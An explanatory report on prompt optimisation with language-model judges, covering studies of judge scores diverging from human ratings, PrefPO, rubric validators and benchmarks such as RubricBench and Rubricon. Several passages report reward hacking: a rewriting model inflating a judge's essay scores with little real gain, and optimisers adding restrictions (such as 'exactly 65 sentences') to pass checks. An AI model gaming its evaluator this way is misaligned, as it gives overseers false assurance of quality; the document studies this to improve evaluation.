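The most direct test would track the judge's score and human ratings of the same outputs throughout a search. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) did this for essays in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One copy of a model, the judge, scored an essay and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. They started from 23 human-written college application essays and ran five rounds of revision. Each model revised every essay under four settings, which produced 92 sequences of drafts per model.

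Pan and colleagues then recruited 23 people with humanities backgrounds to rate the drafts. Three people rated each essay from 1 to 10, and nobody saw more than one draft from the same sequence. The judge and the human raters had the same rubric, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other parts of the rubric, the human scores either stopped improving after the first revision or fell in later ones.

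One of the printed examples shows how a revision can raise a judge's score while adding little. The judge's feedback on an essay about leading a school choral-speaking team called for deeper reflection. The rewriting model added two sentences on trust and inspiring others, which largely repeated a point already in the essay, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round, the model returned the essay unchanged, but the score for detail dropped from 9 to 7. The judge's scores were therefore inconsistent for the same text, as well as too high on average.

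The gap between judge and human scores was clear when the judge and the rewriting model, two copies of the same model, were given the same number of earlier drafts. It was larger with three drafts each than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the two copies to misinterpret the rubric in the same way. They also had GPT-3.5 score each essay separately, with no history, and those scores stayed close to the human ratings.

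That last result is somewhat reassuring for prompt optimisation, because a judge such as SPO's evaluator receives the current outputs but not the search history. However, the separate judge played no part in revising the essays, so its agreement with the human raters doesn't show that it would have stayed accurate if a model had been revising essays to raise the scores it gave.

The effect was weaker with GPT-4. Its scores were still higher than the human ones, but human ratings also rose in the later rounds. Both models are old by now. The judge had a detailed rubric, so vague instructions don't explain the result. The experiment is good evidence that a language model's score can diverge from human opinion when another model keeps revising its work to raise that score. It is only indirect evidence about prompt search, because it revised individual essays, not a prompt that would serve many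 requests.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) compared five fixed prompt versions on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using checks for three tasks with thirty cases each. In one task, the model had to answer questions from supplied documents and cite them. Adding generic rules to the user's prompt reduced the number of Qwen answers that passed from 26 out of 30 to 9. But more explicit instructions about the output format improved both models' results at extracting structured data.

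The fall from 26 to 9 is much too large to dismiss as sampling noise, though the thirty cases are not fully independent because Commey generated them from a smaller set written by hand. The study shows that advice that sounds generally useful can make a model fail a specific requirement. It doesn't show that a generic judge would choose such a prompt, because no judge selected the versions and no optimiser searched for them. The same failure would get through a search only if the judge missed the lost citations or gave them too little weight.

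There is still little evidence from actual prompt searches. None of the experiments described so far tracks human ratings at each step while an optimiser raises a generic judge's score. The graduate students who checked PDO's judge compared outputs only after the search had ended. There is also some evidence that a longer search need not do harm. When Yang and colleagues ran COPRO for sixty iterations with the generic judge on their code-explanation task, requirement accuracy rose by 3.6%. The judge's preferences and the separate requirements evidently overlapped enough on that task for a longer search to help with both.

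## One judge that is told the criteria

The simplest way to make a generic judge detect a missing visa reminder is to write the requirements into its instructions and still ask for a single verdict. The optimiser still receives only one number, or one choice between two outputs.

### Merging several rubrics

AWS's *Define evaluation methods* explains scoring for the prompt optimiser in Amazon Bedrock, a commercial service for running language models. AWS advises developers with several rubrics, or written scoring guides, to merge them into a single judge prompt, which Bedrock then merges with its own. Bedrock's standard judge scores each answer from 0 to 3 for accuracy, completeness and expression. The developer's rubric becomes a fourth dimension on the same scale, with a weight of 0.3 to 0.6. The judge picks the exact weights and adds up the weighted scores.

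Suppose a developer merges the travel assistant's four requirements into one rubric, where 3 means that an itinerary meets all of them and 2 means that it meets most. In this invented case, the judge gives the rubric a weight of 0.3, expression 0.4, and accuracy and completeness 0.15 each. A tidy itinerary without a visa reminder gets 2 on the rubric and 3 on everything else:

$$0.3 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 3 + 0.15 \times 3 + 0.15 \times 3 = 2.7.$$

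Adding the reminder raises the rubric score to 3. But Bedrock also instructs its judge to prefer shorter answers unless the request calls for something else. If the extra lines lower the expression score to 2, the total falls to 2.6, and the optimiser discards the prompt that produced the reminder. This can happen even though the judge was given the requirement and scored the itinerary as meeting it. AWS tells the judge to put the developer's criteria first in a conflict, so a judge that follows this instruction might not deduct the point, but the developer can't tell from the total whether the point was deducted.

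An itinerary that mentions visas but offers to book the hotels would also score 2.7, so a new prompt could add visa reminders to ten itineraries and booking offers to ten others without changing the average. The weights can also vary, because the judge chooses them each time it scores an answer. If the judge gave the rubric a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.3, the same itinerary without a visa reminder would score 2.4 instead of 2.7.

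Merging the requirements saves a lot of computation. A judge with all twenty in its instructions needs 270 calls to score 270 itineraries, while a separate call for each requirement would take 5,400. One judge can also settle conflicts between requirements, for example by accepting a brief weather warning when the user has asked for a short answer. It can still mention the missing reminder in its written comments for the next rewrite, but the score used to decide whether to keep that rewrite still combines all the requirements.

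### How PrefPO uses written criteria

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) optimises prompts using a judge that is told the criteria. It starts with a small pool of prompts, and if the developer supplies only one, a language model writes a second. In each round, PrefPO draws two prompts at random and runs the target model with each. The judge reads the outputs and the written criteria, picks the better outputs and explains what the others lack. A second model call uses this explanation to rewrite the losing prompt, and PrefPO adds the new version to the pool. PrefPO never removes prompts from the pool, so one that loses a comparison by bad luck can be drawn again in a later round.

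Like SPO's evaluator, the judge never sees the prompts, so its standard doesn't change when the optimiser rewrites one. But the model that rewrites the prompts receives the judge's whole conversation, including the criteria the judge will apply in the next round.

For tasks with several criteria, Singhal and colleagues instruct the judge to check each one, but the judge returns only its preferred output and a short explanation. If one itinerary has a visa reminder but no weather warning, and the other has the reverse, the judge has to decide which omission is worse. The developer's list of requirements gives no basis for that decision unless it also ranks them.

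### Results with and without correct answers

Singhal and colleagues first tested PrefPO on nine BBH reasoning tasks, with GPT-4o as the target model and GPT-5 judging the outputs and rewriting the prompts. The judge's main criterion was correctness. In one version it was also given the correct answers to the 50 training questions, while in the other it judged correctness without them.

With the answers, PrefPO's prompts averaged 87.5% accuracy over ten runs per task, nearly the same as MIPROv2 (87.3%) and GEPA (87.0%) and above TextGrad (85.0%). Without the answers, PrefPO averaged 83.9%. Nearly all of the loss came from three tasks. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 77.4% on film recommendations, from 91.5% to 80.7% on geometric shapes, and from 81.8% to 67.7% on disambiguation. On the other six tasks, the two versions were within 1.5 points of each other. Geometric shapes was also the task on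 which PDO's judge had trouble distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

"Without the answers" probably describes only what the judge saw. Singhal and colleagues used a validation set with known answers to choose the final prompt for the BBH tasks, and they mention no exception for these runs. If they chose the prompts in these runs the same way, a developer with no answers at all might get worse results.

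The disambiguation task is to determine which person a pronoun refers to, as in "The chief told the counselor that they took the day off." Singhal and colleagues varied the number of training questions and measured how often the judge preferred the more accurate prompt, counting ties as correct.

| Training questions | Judge right, with answers | Judge right, without answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% | 54% |
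| 15 | 76% | 49% |
| 30 | 89% | 42% |
| 50 | 90% | 45% |

Without the answers, the judge did no better than chance, however many questions it read. The accuracy of the final prompts also stayed flat. With 50 questions, the average rewrite lowered the prompt's accuracy by 5.4 points without the answers and raised it by 10.7 points with them. GPT-5 itself answered only 72% of these questions correctly, and reading more of them couldn't give it the knowledge it lacked.

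The judge did much better where the criteria were easy to check from the text. On a set of instruction-following prompts, it picked the better prompt 82% of the time without reference answers, and rewrites raised the pass rate by an average of 13.6 points. For the travel assistant, the judge must check both whether an itinerary mentions visas and whether the visa rule is right for that traveller. The first is clear from the text, but the second requires facts that adding "the visa information must be correct" to the criteria doesn't supply.

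### Fifty sentences or sixty-five

The instruction-following prompts came from IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a short program can check, such as a minimum length or a banned word. Singhal and colleagues kept the 148 prompts on which GPT-4o had failed at least once in twenty attempts, and optimised each one separately. TextGrad's prompts passed all twenty runs on 84.5% of the items, and PrefPO's on 82.4%. The margins of error are about six points, so the result doesn't show which method is better. Both figures may be slightly inflated, because Singhal and colleagues also used the pass rate over twenty runs to choose which prompt to keep, and they don't describe a fresh set of runs for the final score.

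Singhal and colleagues then looked at how the prompts had reached these scores. In one case, the original prompt required at least 50 sentences and TextGrad's version required exactly 65. They call this prompt hacking, which they define as making a pass more likely by adding restrictions that the criteria don't require. They had GPT-4.1 check each prompt for hacking three times, with its criteria alongside, and took the majority verdict. It flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts, 37% of PrefPO's and 12.8% of the original prompts.

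An optimiser would settle on 65 because language models count their own sentences badly. Suppose that a model's sentence counts are normally distributed around the number in the prompt, with a standard deviation of six sentences, and that the runs are independent. The table uses these assumptions, and the figure of six is invented.

| Sentences requested | At least 50 in one run | At least 50 in all twenty runs |
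|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | about 1 in a million |
| 60 | 95% | 38% |
| 65 | 99% | 88% |

A developer who needs all twenty outputs to pass has a good reason to ask for more than 50 sentences. The extra passes are real, because the outputs do contain at least 50 sentences, as the user wanted. Engineers allow for tolerances in the same way without gaming the specification.

The problem with the new prompt is the word "exactly". The original request set a minimum and no maximum, so a model could stop at 55 sentences when it had finished, or continue to 80 if the subject needed it. The new prompt allows neither, so some outputs will now contain padding and others will leave things out, and a program that counts sentences can't detect either fault. The safety margin is sensible, but the ceiling is useful only for the check. The prompt could have kept the same margin without a ceiling by asking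 for about 65 sentences and never fewer than 50.

GPT-4.1's instructions made a similar distinction, though not always a sensible one. In one worked example, a prompt recommended 950 to 1,100 words but kept the real minimum of 900, which Singhal and colleagues treated as acceptable. In another, a prompt for a newspaper advertisement capped the template at 150 words when the limit was 200. They labelled the cap a hack, although the prompt explained that the user still had to fill in the blanks, which would add words, and many developers would have set the same cap.

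Other changes are harder to defend. One original prompt asked for a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, with a fixed question as its last line. TextGrad's version was 4,002 characters long and banned apostrophes, contractions, accented letters and long dashes throughout the poem to protect the last line. PrefPO's version was 350 characters long, and both prompts passed every run.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO hacks less because it rewrites only the losing prompt, so restrictions are less likely to accumulate. They didn't test this explanation. Length could account for part of the difference. GPT-4.1 checked every line and flagged a prompt for a single extra restriction, so longer prompts had more chances to be flagged. TextGrad's prompts averaged 14.7 times the length of the originals, and PrefPO's averaged 4.7 times.

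Nobody checked the flags by hand. The three votes were usually unanimous, but a model can repeat the same mistake three times. The category is also loose, since 12.8% of the original prompts were flagged, including one that asked for a response in English, which wasn't among the listed criteria. Singhal and colleagues say that hacks make the outputs worse, but they report no comparison of the outputs' quality. The difference between 86% and 37% is large enough to suggest that TextGrad added more restrictions, but the rates are poor estimates of how many prompts would harm a user.

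An instruction to make as few changes as possible reduced PrefPO's flags further, to 31%, but lowered its pass rate from 82.4% to 75.7%. Some of the lost passes may have depended on restrictions, and others on useful clarifications that the instruction also discouraged.

### Whether better wording repairs a judge

The natural fix for a judge that is too lenient or misreads a criterion is to rewrite its rubric. Wahi tried this on the field report's code-quality judge in six rounds, each time comparing its scores for the 54 code directories with the reference scores.

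| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

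The four rubric edits brought no improvement. The last change kept the rubric the same but had the judge write its reasons before the score instead of after it. A language model writes one word after another, so if the score comes first, the reasons can only justify a score already given. AWS also recommends putting the reasons first, but its default prompt in Bedrock puts all the scores before the justification.

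Wahi concludes that constraining the form of an answer works better than giving advice about its content. That is plausible, but the gain from round 5 to round 6 is five directories out of 54, and only three compared with the original prompt. Each round was run only once. The new order was also added to the earlier edits, so its effect on the original rubric is unknown. Another model supplied most of the reference scores, so the table only partly measures agreement with people.

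Changing a judge's prompt produced clear gains in other experiments from 2026. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) used the optimiser GEPA to rewrite the prompts of judges at Nubank, a digital bank. Each judge answered one yes-or-no question about a customer-service conversation. Three analysts had answered the same question, and GEPA could use their majority verdict and their written reasons. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, accuracy on held-out conversations rose from 58.1% to 73.0% for a check on card-delivery data, and from 77.8% to 82.0% for a check on failures to reissue a card.

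A third judge, which checked whether the assistant had verified the customer's input, improved from 68.9% with the hand-written prompt to 88.9% after optimisation. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 77.8%, better than the hand-written prompt. The test set for this check held only about 27 conversations, so the optimised judge got about three more right than the constant answer would have. The gain on card-delivery data is more convincing because that test set held about 245 conversations.

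Gupta and colleagues had more resources than Wahi, including several hundred labelled conversations for each of the larger checks. GEPA tried many revisions and selected among them by how well the judge's verdicts matched the analysts'. A person who writes "be stricter about memory leaks" is guessing at what will change the judge's behaviour. A search can test many such instructions and discard the ones that don't help, if there are enough human verdicts to identify them.

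When the search has only a few verdicts to tune on, it fits the judge to those particular cases. Wahi reports that a judge prompt tuned on 15 directories matched 12 of their 15 scores (80%). On all 54 directories the same prompt matched 28, which implies that it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%). The drop is probably due to overfitting, but engineers seem to have scored the 15 directories and not the others, so the different source of scores may also have contributed.

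Even with plenty of verdicts, an optimised judge can lose its accuracy when the outputs change. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) repeatedly updated judges while the judges scored a stream of 500 turns from German and English shopping conversations. One method, which rewrote only the rubric, cut GPT-5.4-nano's average error by 58% compared with the original prompt. The researchers then abruptly changed the mix of high and low human scores in the stream, and the optimised judge's error rose to 12% above that of the original prompt. After further updates, its error was 25% below that of the original prompt by the end of the stream.

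These are medians over three repeats on one benchmark, and the judge received immediate human scores that a real service would rarely have. Kleinkop and colleagues don't claim to have shown that overfitting caused the setback. The result still matters for prompt optimisation because, after a few rounds, a judge tuned on itineraries from the original prompt is scoring itineraries of a kind nobody has labelled.

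The PromptOps target is also a merged score. For each turn, Kleinkop and colleagues averaged the human ratings for bias, toxicity and personalisation. A judge could predict this average well and still confuse a toxic reply with an overfamiliar one.

Graded examples can improve a judge without any change to the rubric. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) tested a judge for a chemistry assistant at AstraZeneca. Adding eight expert-graded answers to the judge's prompt raised its agreement with the majority of five experts from 0.80 to 0.86. The measure gives half credit when the judge is one step away from the experts on a three-step scale. The test covered ten questions with four ratings each, so the gain is equivalent to removing five one-step disagreements out of 40 ratings.

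### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

Gupta and colleagues also measured how far different judge models agreed with one another. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With the hand-written prompt for the card-reissue check, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had a kappa of 0. With the optimised prompt, their kappa was 0.745, and the kappa for GPT-5 and o3, two reasoning models, was 0.950.

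The starting figure of zero is doubtful. Gupta and colleagues attribute it to GPT-4.1-mini giving the same answer for every conversation. That would make its accuracy about 50% on this evenly balanced test, but they report 77.8% for the same model with the hand-written prompt.

The later figures show that the new prompt removed much of the ambiguity, so that different models read the question in the same way, but they don't show that this reading was right. With the optimised prompt, GPT-4.1-mini still disagreed with the analysts on 18% of conversations. If both it and GPT-4.1 answered "yes" about half the time, the kappa of 0.745 between them means they differed on about 13%, so both gave the same wrong answer on at least 5%. A developer who looked only at the agreement between the models would have missed these cases.

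Agreement with people is a better test, but it depends on whether the people agree. The five experts in the drug-discovery study agreed fairly well on whether an answer was complete, with a kappa of 0.63 on a version of the measure for several raters. For relevance, clarity and staying within the assistant's remit, the figure was between 0.12 and 0.27. One expert thought that a single answer out of 30 fell short of the assistant's remit, while another thought that 13 did. (The low figures for relevance and clarity partly reflect the fact that nearly all the answers were good on those points.)

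Granqvist and colleagues also found that the judge's remaining errors were consistently in one direction on each of two criteria. Before they added the examples, the judge was stricter than the experts on completeness in all seven cases where they differed, and more generous on clarity in all four. It rated one output clear even though the output was only an error message and scored zero on every other criterion. That rating is defensible if clarity means only layout, and the separate ratings made it easy to spot. In a merged score, it would have appeared as a little undeserved credit for a failed answer.

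### Several judges

*Gradient-Guided Multi-Judge Prompt Optimization*, a paper from the ACL 2026 conference on computational linguistics, uses several judges as a reply to the problem of overfitting one evaluator. A prompt that exploits one judge's weakness for lively writing may gain nothing from the others. If the optimiser averages $m$ judges, the panel's proxy gap is the average of theirs:

$$\bar{g}(p) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j(p).$$

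In the earlier example, a judge's two-point bonus for lively writing let a prompt with a true quality of 6 beat one with a true quality of 7. If we add two unbiased judges and average the three scores, the weaker prompt gets 6.67 and the better one wins. But if all three judges add the same two-point bonus, the weaker prompt wins again.

The benefit therefore depends on whether the judges make different mistakes, and the Nubank results suggest that a clear shared rubric reduces those differences. After optimisation, GPT-5 and o3 gave nearly identical verdicts, so a panel of the two would cost twice as much and correct very little. Agreement is a good sign when it comes from a clearer question, but if the rubric leaves out visas, every judge on the panel will probably leave them out too.

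Judges could also have different jobs. Wahi proposes using one model to list the facts, one to argue for a high score, a critic to argue for a low score, and a fourth to decide. The critic would apply fixed limits, such as a maximum of 2 out of 5 for robustness if a memory leak is confirmed. For the travel assistant, a missing visa reminder could limit an itinerary to 2, however pleasant it was to read. These limits would stop good style from making up for a serious omission, which can happen with a merged score and is its main weakness.

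Wahi has not tested the design, and it may not work, because adding such limits to the judge's rubric as text in rounds 3 and 5 of the calibration had brought no gain. A few lines of code could apply the limit reliably, but the code would first need a separate answer on whether the visa reminder is there.

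## Building a separate check for each requirement

A validator checks an output for one requirement. Before a developer can score prompts with validators, someone has to list the requirements, turn each one into a check, and find out whether the checks' results match people's judgements.

### Where the requirements come from

Yang and colleagues drew their travel requirements from three sources. First, they collected prompts that companies and individual developers had published, and had GPT-4o extract the requirements. Second, they had GPT-4o brainstorm ways a travel assistant could fail and propose requirements to prevent those failures. Third, they had three small models answer training requests using the collected prompts, and GPT-4o criticised the answers and suggested missing requirements.

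A program then removed near-duplicates, which left 38 travel requirements. Yang and colleagues dropped those that were too specific, and three annotators each marked up to ten that they considered important. A requirement stayed on the list if at least one annotator had chosen it. This left twenty requirements for travel, and the same process produced twenty each for product descriptions and code explanations. Yang and colleagues required only one vote because they wanted the list to reflect different people's priorities. As a result, the list includes items many developers would leave out, such as tips for travellers with different levels of experience.

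Of the sixty requirements, 25 came from error analysis, 21 from published prompts and 14 from brainstorming. The published prompts were the least useful source. Only three of their 21 requirements were conditional, compared with 21 of the 39 from the other sources. Their requirements also tended to describe what models do anyway. When a prompt left out a requirement from this source, models still satisfied it almost perfectly in 65.2% of cases, compared with 21.5% for requirements from error analysis. Part of that difference is expected, because error analysis starts from things that models got wrong.

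The brainstorming instructions restricted GPT-4o to requirements that a script or a language model could test without outside sources. This may be why the travel list includes a requirement to mention visa rules but none to state them correctly.

A developer could also read outputs and note down whatever is missing. Yang and colleagues worked out how much reading this takes. Suppose a requirement applies to a share $a$ of requests, the model violates it in a share $b$ of those, and the reader notices a violation with probability $c$. To have a 95% chance of finding the problem at least once, the reader needs

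$$N = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1 - abc)}$$

outputs. If the requirement applies to one request in five, the model violates it half the time and the reader never misses a violation, $N$ is 29. For visas the numbers could easily be worse. If only one request in ten is for a trip abroad and the reader notices half of the missing reminders, $N$ rises to 119. The developer would have to start again after every change of model or prompt, whereas a check is reusable.

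### Scripts and judgement

A short script is the best validator for anything that code can count or match. The product-description task has several such requirements, including a minimum of 500 characters and a ban on Markdown formatting. A script gives the same verdict every time and costs almost nothing to run. But only five of the sixty requirements concern format, and none of the twenty for travel can be checked by simply counting or matching.

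Scripts that search for keywords fail in predictable ways on the remaining requirements. A script that searches for "visa" would pass an itinerary that says which restaurants take Visa cards, and fail one that explains how to get an entry permit without using that word. A script that searches for a question mark would accept "Ready for an adventure?" as a follow-up question about the traveller's preferences. In practice, checking tone, relevance and most questions of content requires a language model.

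To build these validators, Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to write an evaluation plan for each requirement. The cheaper GPT-4.1-mini then applied that plan to each output and returned a yes or no. For the visa check, the plan might be to identify the destination, decide whether the trip crosses a border, and look for a statement about that country's visa or entry rules.

A request may not show whether the trip crosses a border. For example, "Plan a 7-day China trip for me in July" doesn't mention where the traveller lives. The evaluation plan could include a rule that the validator should treat such a trip as international unless the request suggests otherwise. Without this rule, the validator might apply the requirement to one candidate prompt's answer and waive it for another's.

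The wording of the requirement matters too. Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o that each requirement should test exactly one thing, and gave "The output should be interesting" as an example of a requirement that is too subjective. Their final list is less strict, with one travel requirement asking for a "friendly, casual, and enthusiastic" output and another for a "clear and engaging" one. If an itinerary is friendly but formal, the verdict on the first depends on whether the validator requires all three qualities. Splitting that requirement into three would make the verdicts clearer, but tone would then count three times in the average.

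*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for generating such checks automatically. One of its examples shows how a conditional check can wrongly fail an answer. The criterion said that if an answer about the anaesthetic lidocaine mentions its status as an essential medicine, it must describe that status correctly. The validator failed an answer that never mentioned the status. Its instructions were only to judge whether the response satisfied the criterion. Yang and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by starting the plan for a conditional requirement with a check of whether it applies, and by telling the validator to return a pass if it doesn't.

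### Agreement with people

To test the language-model validators, Yang and colleagues sampled up to ten passes and ten fails for each requirement, 1,095 verdicts in all. One person reviewed them and agreed with 95.6% of them on average. Aiming for equal numbers of passes and fails was sensible because most verdicts are passes, so a purely random sample would contain few fails to check.

Agreement varied between requirements, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points around the average. The rate for any single check is also uncertain, because it is based on about twenty verdicts. If the reviewer agreed with the visa validator on 18 out of 20, a 95% confidence interval for its true agreement rate would run from about 70% to 97%. Only one person reviewed the verdicts, so there is no measure of how often people disagree with one another. If the reviewer saw the validator's verdict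 before deciding, that could also have raised the agreement.

Validators do much worse on specialist material, where even a narrow yes-or-no question can be hard. Tkachenko and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini's verdicts with those of experts on questions from fields such as finance and physics. On a subset of 367 criteria that they checked by hand, the model's verdicts matched the experts' 72.5% of the time, while those of people without the expertise matched 64.0% of the time. The result isn't directly comparable with the 95.6%, because Yang and colleagues had revised their validators on training data until agreement was high.

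Repeating a check doesn't help much with this kind of error. GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed across eight runs on 97.2% of criteria, so a majority vote would not correct most of its mistakes.

### Requirement accuracy

Requirement accuracy combines the validators' verdicts into one score, the average pass rate over all requirements and inputs:

$$A(p) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_j\big(x_i,\, M(p, x_i)\big)$$

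Here $m$ is the number of requirements, $n$ is the number of inputs, and $v_j$ is 1 if validator $j$ passes the target model's output for input $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. The list of requirements stays the same throughout the search and includes those the prompt doesn't state, so deleting the visa line from a prompt doesn't make the standard easier to meet.

The next table shows invented verdicts on four answers from one candidate prompt. All the travellers live in the United States, and bad weather could disrupt all four trips.

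| Request | Friendly | No bookings | Weather warning | Visa reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China in July | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Vietnam in October | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Chicago in January | pass | pass | pass | doesn't apply |
| New Orleans in August | pass | pass | pass | doesn't apply |

The assistant never mentions visas when it should. Yang and colleagues count a requirement as passed when it doesn't apply, which would give the prompt 2 out of 4 for visas. If those two cases were left out, it would get 0 out of 2.

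| Treatment of inapplicable cases | Visa pass rate | Requirement accuracy | Accuracy after fixing the visa reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as passes | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Leave out | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Some requirements apply only to certain requests, such as a visa reminder for trips abroad. Counting the other requests as passes makes the prompt look better and reduces the reward for fixing it. The reward is halved if the requirement applies to half the requests, and it shrinks further as the condition becomes rarer. With twenty requirements and thirty requests, of which three are for trips abroad, an assistant that never mentions visas would still pass the visa check 90% of the time. Adding the three missing reminders would raise requirement accuracy, the share of all checks passed, by only 0.005. The optimiser could gain as much by making three more answers sound friendly.

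Excluding the inapplicable cases raises the reward to 0.05 but makes the score noisier, because only three answers now determine the visa rate. If the sample contains no international trips, the rate can't be calculated. It is safer to choose requests so that each condition comes up often enough, and to look at the pass rates for conditional requirements separately. The same bias probably inflates Yang and colleagues' results for conditional requirements, which models already met less reliably than the others.

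Requirement accuracy also gives every requirement the same weight, so a missing visa reminder lowers the score as much as a stiff tone. Tkachenko and colleagues use weights of 5 for a critical criterion, 3 for a major one and 1 for a minor one, and divide the weight of the criteria passed by the total weight. If the visa reminder is critical, the weather warning and the ban on bookings are major, and the tone is minor, the China answer scores 7 out of 12, or 0.58, instead of 0.75. The weights are subjective, but the developer can read and change them.

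### The cost of the checks

A search with nine candidate prompts and thirty inputs needs 270 calls for an overall rating, but 5,400 for twenty separate checks. Yang and colleagues ran each optimiser on sixty starting prompts, so one optimiser with these checks needed 324,000 validator calls.

| Method of scoring 270 outputs | Language-model calls |
|---|---|
| One overall rating per output | 270 |
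| Twenty separate checks | 5,400 |
| Fifteen separate checks and five scripts | 4,050 |
| All twenty checks in one call per output | 270 |

Five scripts would be realistic for product descriptions but not for travel. Batching helps with both. In another experiment, on a website-building agent, Yang and colleagues gave one evaluator all 25 requirements at once. Batched calls are longer, and a model returning 25 verdicts may overlook a requirement, much as target models do when given too many instructions. But a batched evaluator can still return a verdict for each requirement.

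Using separate checks raises the cost of each round by less than it raises the number of calls. For about $5 per run, Yang and colleagues could test nine rounds of prompts with separate checks or sixty with a generic judge, so a round with separate checks cost less than seven times as much. The difference in cost is smaller because they also had to pay for the target model's outputs, which cost the same however many checks are run. The sixty rounds took 2.8 times as long as the nine, since checks can run in parallel but each round has to wait for the one before it.

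For a small team, the biggest burden may be the time people spend on review. Reviewing twenty verdicts for each of twenty requirements means reading up to 400 itineraries and verdicts. At a minute each, that takes nearly seven hours, and the team has to repeat some of the work whenever a validator changes.

### Criteria written by models

A language model can write a plausible list of requirements in seconds, but the list may be worse than one written by people. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses in which people had preferred one to the other. The pairs are deliberately difficult, and in many of them the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. For each request, two annotators independently wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the lists.

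Judges then chose between the responses using no criteria, criteria they had written themselves, or the human criteria. The table shows how often four of the seven judges chose the response that people preferred.

| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
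| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Every judge did better with criteria it wrote itself than with none, but human-written criteria helped far more. All seven judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human criteria than with their own. Without criteria, two judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing, because so many of the pairs contained a misleadingly attractive response. The differences would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. All four models now have successors.

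In one request, the user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human criteria required the response to notice the missing rate, ask for it and avoid calculating from a guess. The model instead treated the task as a calculation, and its criteria checked the arithmetic under an assumed rate. As a result, a response that invented a 3% rate beat one that asked the user for the rate.

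Zhang and colleagues also matched the lists item by item. Five methods of generating criteria recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion, which Zhang and colleagues call the hallucination rate. That name is too harsh, because most human lists had four to six items and three of the methods produced an average of thirteen or more. A list of fifteen that covered five human criteria once each would have a hallucination rate of 67% even if the other ten were sensible. The human criteria that the methods missed are a more serious problem than the extra criteria they generated.

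Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57% accuracy when Zhang and colleagues increased the number of generated rubrics, but it reached 75.4% with two human criteria and 85.3% with up to eight.

Even with the human criteria, the best judges were wrong about 15% of the time. In one case, the judge noted that a response lacked the complete code that the criteria required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. A program that adds up separate verdicts can't discard a verdict in this way, but its total will include any wrong verdicts.

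RubricBench's annotators wrote new criteria for every request, whereas the prompt search for the travel assistant uses one list for all requests. A shared list takes much less work, but it has to cover situations its author hasn't seen, so it needs conditional requirements.

### Criteria that a weak answer can pass

Rubricon tries to improve generated criteria by testing them on real answers. GPT-5.1 writes five draft lists for a request, and a validator applies them to five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one. For each criterion $c$, Rubricon calculates the difference

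$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of strong answers} - \text{pass rate of weak answers}.$$

It keeps the draft with the highest average difference and adds criteria for anything the draft seems to miss. It then removes criteria with $e(c)$ below −0.10, since weak answers pass those noticeably more often. A language model also flags "shallow" criteria, which an evasive or poor answer could satisfy.

In one example, a user writes that a friend has eaten peanuts, has severe throat swelling and is struggling to breathe. The first list included a criterion that the answer must not suggest the situation is safe to manage at home, which a response can pass without saying anything useful. Rubricon then added a criterion against stating with certainty that the condition is anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed it by naming the condition outright, while Gemini 2.5 Flash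 passed by saying that it "could be" anaphylaxis. Gemini's answer ranked higher under the new list, although Claude's ranked higher under criteria written by physicians. After Rubricon removed seven criteria, including these two, Claude's answer ranked higher again.

The travel checks have the same weakness. Suppose the assistant answers the request for a winter weekend in Chicago with "Sounds like a wonderful trip, have fun!" The reply is friendly and offers no bookings, and the visa rule doesn't apply. If inapplicable cases count as passes, this useless answer meets three of the four requirements and scores 0.75.

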